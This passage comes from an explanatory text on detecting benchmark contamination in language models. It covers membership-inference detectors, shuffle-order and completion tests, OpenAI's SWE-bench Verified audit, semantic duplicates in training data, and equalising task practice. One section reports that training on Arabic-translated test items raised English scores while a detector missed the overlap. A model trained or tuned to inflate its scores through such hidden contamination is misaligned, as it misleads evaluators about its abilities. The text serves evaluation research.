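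Their evidence on copyrighted books has the same weakness. They set the test's threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023, then applied it to excerpts from 100 books in Books3, a collection of copyrighted books. In nearly 90 of those 100 books, the test flagged more than half of the excerpts as text GPT-3 had seen. On books chosen in the same way as those used to set the threshold, Das and colleagues' blind word classifier had an AUROC of 91.4%, against 88.0% for Min-K%. GPT-3 may well have trained on the Books3 books, but the test may have flagged them only because they were written before 2023.

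MIMIR avoids the difference in dates by taking seen and unseen texts from the training and test parts of the same public collection, the Pile. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) used it to test five detectors on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters: log-loss, Min-K%, the loss minus a second model's loss, the loss divided by the text's compressed size, and a comparison of the text with slightly altered copies. No detector reached an AUROC of 60% on any kind of text except GitHub code.

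Duan and colleagues give two main explanations. The first is that developers train on an enormous amount of text and usually go through it about once, which leaves only a faint trace of any one document. Detection improved when a model had gone through the same data several times. The second is that unseen text overlaps with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in the unseen Wikipedia texts also occurred in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in unseen GitHub code. A company that tests for leaks of its private code should expect similar overlap, since most of the code's short fragments are probably in public code already.

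Later detectors have improved on this only slightly. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that adjusts each token's loss for the model's uncertainty at that point, much as Min-K%++ does, and counts only the first occurrence of each token in a text. The reported improvement in average AUROC is up to 3.5%.

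Detection can work when the text leaves a stronger trace in the model. Shi and colleagues inserted 200 questions from each of four benchmarks into 27 million tokens of ordinary text, trained LLaMA 7B on the mixture, and kept another 200 from each benchmark as unseen examples. Min-K% had an average AUROC of 86%, and plain perplexity had 84%. But 27 million tokens is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, and the result depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a learning rate ten times lower reduced the AUROC from 91% to 64%. These methods therefore seem better suited to detecting a small dataset that a developer used late in training than one web page among billions.

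### Many weak signals together

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when the tester combines many documents. A benchmark has hundreds of questions to combine, which helps a good deal.

If scores follow a normal distribution, an AUROC of 55% means that seen questions score on average about 0.18 standard deviations higher than unseen ones. That gap is too small to tell whether a single question was seen. But with 500 seen and 500 unseen questions, the difference between the averages has a standard error of only √(2/500) ≈ 0.063 standard deviations. The gap is then nearly three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

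Combining documents also magnifies every other difference between the two groups. For example, slightly rarer names in the unseen questions could just as easily produce a gap of 0.18 standard deviations, which would look equally convincing with 500 questions in each group.

### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares a test set with shuffled copies of itself, which avoids having to compare seen with unseen text. If a model has never seen the set, and the questions are in no meaningful order, the published order should be no more likely than any other. A model trained on the published file may have learned which question follows which, so it may give that order a higher probability.

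The tester joins all the questions into one long text and calculates its log probability in the published order and in m random orders. If b of the shuffled versions are at least as likely as the published one, then

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

The 99 shuffles and the published order make 100 orders, and for a clean model the published order is equally likely to have any rank among them.

| Shuffles at least as likely as the published order | p-value |
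|---|---|
| 0 of 99 | 0.01 |
| 4 of 99 | 0.05 |
| 49 of 99 | 0.50 |

A model that was not trained on the test set would assign the published order a higher probability than all 99 shuffled orders in only about one test in a hundred. With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, even if the model has memorised the whole file. A lower p-value requires more shuffles, and the model must process the whole test set again for each one.

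Oren and colleagues therefore use a second version of the test. They cut the set into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffle the questions within each block. For every block they calculate

s = ln p(published order) − average ln p(shuffled orders)

and use a t-test to check whether the average of s is above zero. This can give very small p-values because the evidence from all the blocks adds up.

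To see how sensitive the test is, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, which included between 1 and 100 copies of each of ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets with ten or more copies, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for one set with ten copies, but missed all three sets with a single copy. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

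They also tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions. They regard this result as borderline because they ran so many tests.

### Why the order has to be fixed and arbitrary

The order test can give a false positive if the published order follows a pattern. If the teachers sorted their questions from easy to hard, or grouped the questions about libraries, almost any model would assign that order a higher probability than a random one. Oren and colleagues checked for this with BioMedLM, which could not have seen the benchmarks because it was trained only on biomedical papers. It showed no significant preference for the published order on seven of the eight benchmarks. The eighth, MMLU, is split into many files, and they excluded the 14 on which the test flagged BioMedLM.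 On the remaining files, the p-values for Llama 2 and Mistral were 0.014 and 0.011, which they treat as suggestive rather than as proof.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports much stronger results for multilingual benchmarks. At a threshold of 0.001, the test flagged sets including XQuAD and XCOPA for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. XQuAD asks several questions about each passage, so its published order could be a natural one. But if that were the whole explanation, one would expect the test to flag Gemma's base model too, and it did not.

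The order test also works only if the training text could have contained the questions in the order being tested. The teachers have not published their 500 questions in any order. If the questions leaked through a provider's logs, one at a time and in a different sequence for each test, no model could learn to favour any one order. The order test would then find nothing, even if the model had memorised every question.

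The teachers could prepare for one kind of leak by shuffling their file once, at random, and keeping every copy in that order. If someone later passed the file to a developer, a model trained on several copies of it might assign the questions a higher probability in that order than in others. Because the order was random, the questions themselves could not explain the difference. Oren and colleagues recommend the same precaution to people who publish benchmarks.

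### Giving the model half a question

In a completion test, the tester gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it continues with the original words. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so it also works on closed models.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used this test on Qwen2.5, a family of Alibaba models that had done very well on mathematics. They cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and had the model continue with its most likely next token at every step. One prompt read "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and solved it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question, about divisors.

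This table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from the public MATH set, and the LiveMathBench version is from May 2025.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 0% |

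Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so it could not have trained on problems from 2025. Its completion rate falls to zero on those problems, and Llama's rates are low throughout, so the MATH-500 problems are probably not just easy to guess. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the wording, compared with 2.0% of the LiveMathBench problems.

Reproducing a question shows that the model has seen it, but not how much this raised its score. Wu and colleagues studied this effect through an odd result in reinforcement learning, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when its rewards were random, while Llama did not. Part of the improvement came from learning the expected answer format. They attribute much of the rest to training that made the model more likely to give answers it had already memorised.

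To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the same model on those. The model improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones. They conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the earlier result. The comparison supports this conclusion, but imperfectly, because long decimal arithmetic is unlike the problems in MATH-500, and they also had to change the reward to give partial credit for nearly correct answers.

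### How often completion tests go wrong

Even the new problems produced a few exact matches when the models were given more of the text. With 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 and Llama completed 3. Anand studied such errors in *How Much Is Left Matters* (November 2026).

Anand tested seven open models on MATH-500 and on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, and the 2025 problems are newer than four of them. A completion counted as a match if it was exact or had a score of at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

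The library question shows how the test can give a false alarm. It has 19 words, so a 60% cut leaves eight for the model to complete: "out 50 books. How many books are left?" A model that has never seen the question might well write "out 30 books. How many books are left?" Seven of the eight words match, which gives a ROUGE-L score of about 0.88. An 80% cut leaves only "many books are left", which almost any model would reproduce exactly.

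These are the false-positive rates on the AIME problems, averaged over the seven models:

| Share of the problem shown | Exact match | ROUGE-L of 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 13.1% |

Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after the first 80% of the text. Exact match flagged 6.2% of the 2026 problems, even though no model could have seen them.

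The number of remaining words also affected the results on MATH-500. With a 60% cut, the ROUGE-L test flagged 31.5% of problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when at most eight words were left, but only 5.5% when at least 25 were left. Across the seven models, 49% to 73% of flags came from the short endings.

Before running the main experiment, Anand wrote down four predictions. One was that stock phrases shared by many problems would account for at least 30% of the flags, but they accounted for only 21%. More of the flags occurred because the first part of a problem determined its ending, for example when the last words referred back to a quantity already defined.

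Comparing results with other models removes most of these false alarms. Anand counted a flag only if models from other families mostly failed to complete the same problem. At a 60% cut, 11.4% of MATH-500 remained flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 5.8% for the smaller Qwen model, but at most 1.6% for the other five models. The study therefore supports Wu and colleagues' main finding, which used exact matches at 60%, but casts doubt on results that rely on ROUGE-L or on an 80% cut. Anand recommends leaving at least 15 words to complete. Few school word problems are long enough, and the library question would need to be about twice as long.

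Even a long completion does not always prove that a model was trained on the text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of texts that models completed even after researchers had filtered them out of the training data. One is a list of American presidents with their terms of office, and another counts through the days of December. Any model that has learned the presidents in order can continue the list of presidents without having seen that page. In a replication, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that many of the passages a small model could recite were software licences and similar boilerplate. A company that gives a model half of a private file should therefore concentrate on long passages with arbitrary names or constants.

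### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Completion tests follow a fixed procedure, so they may miss text that a model has memorised. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI instead used one model to question the others.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, in the same format as SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and removed the faulty ones. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

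OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which was not explicitly requested in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a remark that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework used in the task. The model was apparently recalling Django's release notes.

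To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 received the task's number, description, tests and original human-written fix. It then had 15 turns to draw out details the other model should not have been able to give, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information the replies contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

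All three models reproduced specific details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received the task's number and a fragment of its description. It named the right file and function and wrote out the new condition from the fix.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for another task, quoted a comment in the code word for word, and reproduced the four lines that the fix had removed.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number. It reproduced details of the description and the corrected pattern for checking usernames.

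The Gemini example is the most convincing of the three, because a task number contains no information about the solution. The Claude example is weaker evidence about the benchmark, because the lines it quoted were in the project's public code before the fix, and a model trained on that code might have produced them from the task's topic. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks the models could reproduce. It also mentions no trial on unpublished tasks, which would have shown how often 15 turns of questioning produce a convincing match through inference or accidental hints.

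The audit also examined the tests. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
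| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, for example, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct solution fails if it uses any other name.

The faulty tests and the contamination make each other worse. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks with faulty tests. A model that failed all of these but solved every other task would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, just above the record of 80.9%. Further progress would increasingly have to come from tasks where remembering the original fix helps. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, stopped reporting them and urged other developers to do the same. The same questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-bench Pro.

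### When later training hides the evidence

A model can lose the ability to recite a text while keeping some of the benefit of having trained on it. Anand's seven models included two that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math models further on a stronger model's written reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that one of the originals, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 exactly. DeepSeek's version completed 2.6%.

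Anand considers this only a probable miss, because the further training may have removed the memory of the answers as well as the questions. If so, the low rate would be correct. Scores on altered versions of the problems could help determine whether it is.

Ordinary assistant training may have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues measured an exact-match rate of 21.2% for the base model Qwen2.5-7B, and Anand measured 8.8% for its instruction-tuned version. The two studies did not score completions in exactly the same way, which may explain some of the difference. Anand also cites Han Wang and colleagues, who found that a short stage of reinforcement learning can conceal contamination from earlier fine-tuning. When they contaminated reasoning models with worked solutions, detectors did little better than chance.

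Testing the base model avoids much of this, but outsiders can do so only if the developer releases it. Most people can use a closed model only after all the later training.

### Unpublished questions as a control

Most false alarms come from text that a model can predict without having seen it. Running the detector on never-published questions measures how common they are. If it flags 5% of questions that no model can have seen, its false-positive rate on questions of that kind is 5%. Such questions are called a negative control because the correct result for them is known to be negative.

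The control works best if the unpublished questions are chosen at random. Suppose the teachers pick 100 of their 500 questions at random, never send them to anyone, and use the other 400 to test commercial models. Both groups then have the same authors, dates and topics, apart from random variation, so a detector can't separate them by the features that skewed its results on WikiMIA. When one of the providers later releases a model with public weights, the teachers can test it on all 500 questions on their own computer.

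Suppose the detector flags 15% of the 400 questions and 5% of the 100. The difference of 10 points has a margin of error of about 5.5, so some of the 400 have probably leaked. The teachers can estimate how many:

share seen = (flag rate − false-positive rate)/(detection rate − false-positive rate)

If the detector finds every question the model has seen, the share of seen questions is 0.10/0.95, or about 42 of the 400. If it finds only 30% of them, the share is 0.10/0.25, or 160 questions. The control gives the false-positive rate but not the detection rate. To measure the detection rate, the teachers would need questions they know the model has seen.

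When nobody planned ahead, the unpublished questions may differ from the published ones in style or date, so a second control can help. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, repeats the test on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. Any difference the blind model shows between the two groups must come from the data themselves. For language models, a version from before the questions were published could serve as the blind model. If the new model's loss is 0.20 lower on the published questions than on the unpublished ones, and the old model's is 0.15 lower, exposure can account for only the remaining 0.05.

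The control works only if the 100 reserved questions stay secret. If they have also leaked, the detector will flag both groups equally often and the leak will go unnoticed. Once the teachers have used the reserved questions to test a provider's current model, those questions are no longer a reliable control for its next one. A company testing models on private code can get a new control more easily, because its programmers write new code every day. It can compare files that may have leaked with files from the past week, as long as the kind of code has not changed much.

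### When the tests find nothing

A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. The order test missed every set that appeared only once in the training data, and the completion test found almost nothing in models whose predecessors could reproduce half of MATH-500. None of these methods reliably finds reworded training text. Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in texts that models had trained on, and the detectors often classified the edited texts as unseen with more confidence than texts that were not in the training data.

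Suppose the teachers run a completion test on all 500 questions and it flags none. With 95% confidence, the true flag rate is below about 3/500, or 0.6%. If the test finds every question the model has seen, at most three could have been in its training data. But if later training has weakened the traces and the test finds only one in twenty, the limit rises to 0.6%/0.05 = 12%, or 60 questions. If the model would have got all 60 wrong without having seen them, its score could be 12 percentage points too high.

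## Overlap without copying: paraphrases and practice on the task

Training can improve a model's performance on a question that was never in its training data in any wording. Suppose a developer trains a model on several thousand word problems, none much like the library question. The model may learn that such problems have a single whole number as the answer, that every number in the text usually matters, and that "How many are left?" calls for subtraction. These habits help with all 500 of the teachers' questions, but not much with geometry and not at all with a legal contract. A detector of memorised text would find nothing, because the model has memorised none of the questions.

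### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's public training data for semantic duplicates. They took a 1% random sample of the pretraining text and all of the later training data, about 260 gigabytes altogether, and embedded all of it. For each test item, they considered only the 0.1% of passages with the most similar embeddings. They took up to 100 of these from each of five datasets and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each passage was a semantic duplicate of the test item. A stronger Gemini model checked the positive verdicts.

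| Benchmark | Content | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short programming tasks | Semantic duplicates of every test item |
| CodeForces | Programming contest problems | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% of the problems |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set |
| MuSR | Long reasoning problems | No duplicates |

The exact copies were a mistake that the Olmo team has since corrected. The semantic duplicates had passed the team's normal filtering, and other developers' filters would also have caught few of them. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published methods to the duplicates they had found, the best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

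They describe their shares as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and their first judge missed many partial duplicates. The CodeForces share may not be a lower bound, because the first judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had labelled as non-duplicates. With 100 passages per problem, a false-positive rate of 1.4% after both checks would give about three quarters of the problems at least one false duplicate (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.76). The MBPP result is safer, since 40% of the passages sampled for it were duplicates.

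### Training on half a benchmark

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 further on copies or rewritten versions of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark for each of the three, using TrueDetective for MuSR, the science test ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

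| Training material | Half used in training | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: heavily rewritten duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic: none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic: paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
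| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, training on rewritten duplicates of one half raised accuracy on the other half by 22 points, while accuracy on the related benchmark barely changed. The paper calls this pattern shallow generalisation. If the first half had been a public test and the second half its matched private set, the public–private gap after this training would have been 87.5 − 87.9 = −0.4 points, and a tester who looked only at the gap would have seen no sign of a problem. A small gap therefore does not rule out narrow preparation, and the tester needs a different test of the same skill to detect it.

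The study's related benchmarks were not very good at detecting broader improvement. On TrueDetective, Olmo 3 scored only slightly above the 24% expected from guessing, and a model that is nearly guessing has little chance of showing a modest improvement. The margin of error on the difference between two of its scores is also about 9 points, so the flat result could hide a fairly large gain. ARC-Challenge tests science questions rather than logic puzzles. HumanEval was a closer match for MBPP. After training on MBPP duplicates, the model's HumanEval score rose by almost 12 points, more than its score on the unseen half of MBPP. Training on the duplicates seems to have improved the model's ability to write short programs in general.

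Some of the MuSR gain may also have come from the worked solutions, since a better teacher model produced larger gains. To check whether the subject alone mattered, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate passages most similar to MuSR, and accuracy hardly changed. But even the closest passages had a similarity of only about 0.4, so they may have been too different to teach the model much.

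In a more realistic experiment, they mixed duplicates into ordinary training data. They estimated the dose from MBPP: 40% of the top 0.1% of passages makes 0.04% of the data, or 4 duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, three models did better than copies of themselves trained only on the ordinary examples:

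| Model | Gain on the 125 questions with duplicates | Gain on 125 unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

This amount of duplication is realistic for a common kind of task such as MBPP's, but not for MuSR, which had no natural duplicates. Ten passes also exposed the models to rewritten versions of each question 40 times. After five passes, the two Qwen models showed gains on the unseen questions but Olmo 3 did not. The Qwen results are more convincing for that reason, and because part of Olmo 3's later lead came from a decline in the model it was compared with.

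### Giving every model the same practice

If practice is hard to detect, a tester can try to equalise it instead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this for the 56 base models in their study, in which the newer ones led by 19 points on GSM8K and by 7 on MMLU at equal pretraining compute. The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate each model's pretraining compute as C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.
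2. Collect practice material for the task that does not come from the test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 worked mathematics problems.
3. Train every model on the same material for the same number of passes, in this case three.
4. Test all the models before and after this practice.
5. Fit a curve to each set of scores and compare the newer models' lead.

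The curve is

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, r is the accuracy expected from guessing, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. After the practice, θ was about half a point on both tests.

Older models gained much more from the practice than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already practiced a lot. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the effect deliberately by training the older models on the practice material. The trained models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than their original versions. These leads disappeared once both groups had received the full practice.

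Another experiment helps separate practice from contamination. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, can be scored by which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this scoring. When the prompt instead listed four lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

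Giving the models equal practice on the task changed their GSM8K rankings by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one model moved 21 places. Differences in practice therefore matter for choosing between models, not only for historical comparisons.

The training takes a moderate amount of computation. For a model with 70 billion parameters, three passes through 200 million tokens of mathematics take about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (600 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.03% of the computation needed to pretrain it on 2 trillion tokens. But the tester has to repeat the training for every model, needs access to each model's weights or a way to train it, and must find enough suitable material. The teachers could easily buy school word problems, but a company testing models on its own unusual programming language probably couldn't buy suitable material.

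The choice of training data also matters. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four mathematics datasets, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. Reinforcement learning on that question teaches the model the format. The model then answers every test question several times, and the training rewards the most common answer to each, without using the answer key.

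Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other groups had trained from it. In the published results, those models beat the original by an average of 27 points. Once all the models had received the same practice, the difference almost vanished, although DeepSeek's version kept a consistent lead. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

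Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an awkward model for this purpose, because Wu and colleagues had shown that it could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word. Practice on those problems may have helped the original model recall memorised answers, which would also close the gap. Wang and Heckel also found small gaps on AIME 2024 and 2025, where half the problems are too recent for the model to have memorised, so recall is unlikely to explain everything.

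A score after equal practice estimates how well a model would do with preparation, which is useful to a company that plans to train the model further. The ordinary score is more relevant to someone who wants to use the model as it is.

### Predicting scores from word counts

Practice is one way for training text to favour a test. Training text can also favour a test simply by using the same words. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured this with unigram cross-entropy, which compares how often words occur in two collections of text and ignores their order:

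H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of the test, and P(w) is its share of the training text. A lower cross-entropy means that the test's words are more common in the training text. Suppose half the words in a test are "apples" and half are "crates". If "apples" makes up 1 in 1,024 words of the training text and "crates" 1 in 4,096, the cross-entropy is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11 bits. If both words were four times as common in the training text, it would be 9 bits.

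Kim and colleagues trained models with 0.4 to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on four public collections of web text, using the same recipe. The collection with the lower cross-entropy for a given benchmark generally produced the better score on it. For the largest model, cross-entropy correctly ranked three of the collections on all eight benchmarks they plotted. A random ranking would be right one time in six for each benchmark, though results on related benchmarks tend to agree.

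A collection that uses more scientific words probably also explains more science, so this comparison cannot show that the words themselves matter. Kim and colleagues therefore selected documents within a single collection, keeping the 20% that best matched the vocabulary of seven target benchmarks, and trained models on the same number of tokens as before. At 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy on the targets rose by 4.1 points with one collection and 2.7 with another. With the second collection, accuracy on four other benchmarks rose by only 0.8 points, less than the typical variation between training runs. Removing documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark still left 3.4 of the 4.1 points, so copied questions explain little of the gain.

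The measure did not rank the collections correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English, so it would be a poor guide to the teachers' word problems. The study covers base models that choose the most probable answer, and the effect may fade after later training. A company that tests models on its own code could use the measure to check whether its training text has become more similar to that code over the years, without searching for matching passages. But the result would show only a change in vocabulary, and the company would still have to work out how much that change lowered the loss.

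### Hiding test questions in Arabic

Translation removes almost all shared words while keeping the content. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small open models on English questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of a benchmark's test items in Arabic, then tested them in English. They also measured how often each model gave the same answer to a question in English, Arabic and French. Random guessing among four options would give the same answer in all three languages 6% of the time.

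| Model | English MMLU, no Arabic items | English MMLU, all Arabic items | Agreement, no Arabic items | Agreement, all Arabic items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% | 23.9% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% | 9.0% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% | 17.6% | 34.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% | 27.4% | 85.1% |

All four models improved on the English questions, and their scores rose with each increase in the Arabic share. Min-K%++, a detector that looks for unusually probable words, failed to detect the overlap. Its AUROC on MMLU was between 33% and 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement between languages would be an unreliable detector too, because Mistral had the largest gain in accuracy but the smallest gain in agreement. Gemma's answers agreed across languages on 85% of questions, but it answered only 28% of the English ones correctly, so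 it must mostly have been repeating the same wrong answers.

Some of the gain could come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions rather than from the translated items, because models that received more Arabic items also received more training in total, and Abbas and colleagues held out no test items. Results were mixed on XQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a passage it is given. Mistral's score there fell from 0.30 to 0.11.

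Translated contamination does happen outside experiments, as the German versions of GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data showed.

### When practice is a skill

Practice on the task can still be legitimate. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, at 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban the practice, and other athletes took it up. The training really did make runners better in thin air, and practice may likewise make a model better at fixing bugs.

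Practice can also carry over to new tests. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried, by 4.7 to 20 points. Four of these benchmarks came out after they had collected the tasks, and the pooled improvement on those four was significant (p = 0.004). The 20-point gain represents only four more tasks solved, 5 out of 20 instead of 1. All three researchers work at Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks.

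Their reading of the model's work suggests that the practice helped by making it more careful to implement every requirement and check its work against the instructions. Before training, the median failed attempt on one benchmark already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Such care is useful in any programming, but all six benchmarks specifically reward it because they use automated checks much like those in the training tasks.

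Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, found much less transfer. They tested seven public models that had been trained for tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified and had gained 13 to 33 points on that benchmark. In the new tests, the models had to write, complete or repair single functions in Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, and solve LiveCodeBench problems. Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons, and no model improved on all four tests. Two of the models sometimes failed to follow the required format, but most of the others didn't improve much either.

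The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. Kimi is far larger than the seven models, which have 7 or 32 billion parameters, and Mehta and colleagues used only reinforcement learning. DeepSWE-Preview, the one model that improved on most of Shibaev and colleagues' tests, had also received only reinforcement learning, but its gains were small and one model is weak evidence. Mehta and colleagues also tested only complete tasks in which the model works as an agent, while Shibaev and colleagues asked for single functions without any tools. Practice may well help with the first kind of work and not the second.

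Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a more fundamental objection to worrying about narrow gains. If developers can train a model on every common task, users may not care whether it generalises beyond them. They accept that covering every common task is a reasonable aim, but want developers to state it openly. The objection is weaker for people who need the model to do something new, since nobody can train it on a task that does not exist yet.

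### Three claims and three transfer tests

Whether a gain counts thus depends on the claim someone wants to make. Suppose a developer has two versions of a model that differ only in that one has practised on 20,000 word problems. Without the practice, the model scores 60% on the teachers' questions, and with it 75%. The developer could make a narrow claim about word problems, a broader one about school mathematics, or a very broad one about reasoning. Each needs its own transfer test, here with 500 questions:

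| Claim about the practised model | Transfer test | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is better at school word problems | New word problems by authors who used other textbooks | 58% | 71% |
| It is better at school mathematics | Exam questions on geometry, fractions and graphs | 55% | 58% |
| It reasons better | Logic puzzles and planning tasks with hardly any arithmetic | 50% | 50% |

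The margin of error on each difference is about 6 points. The 13-point gain supports the first claim, and most of the gain on the teachers' questions carries over. The 3-point gain leaves the second claim undecided, and the developer would need about 2,200 questions for a gain of that size to be twice its standard error. The results don't support the third claim, although a gain of 5 points could have gone undetected. Even a clear gain on logic puzzles would not be enough for such a broad claim if the developer had also bought practice material for them. Supporting that claim would take several tests with little in common.

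A transfer test must measure the skill in question, and *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends checking this with data from many models. If two tests measure the same skill, models that do well on one should do well on the other. The correlation between models' estimated abilities was 0.99 for the easy and hard parts of ARC, but only 0.80 for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. However, a high correlation may only reflect differences in model size, as in Ivanov's comparison of log-losses. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared tests of common sense with tasks that should require it. None of the correlations remained significant after controlling for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks.

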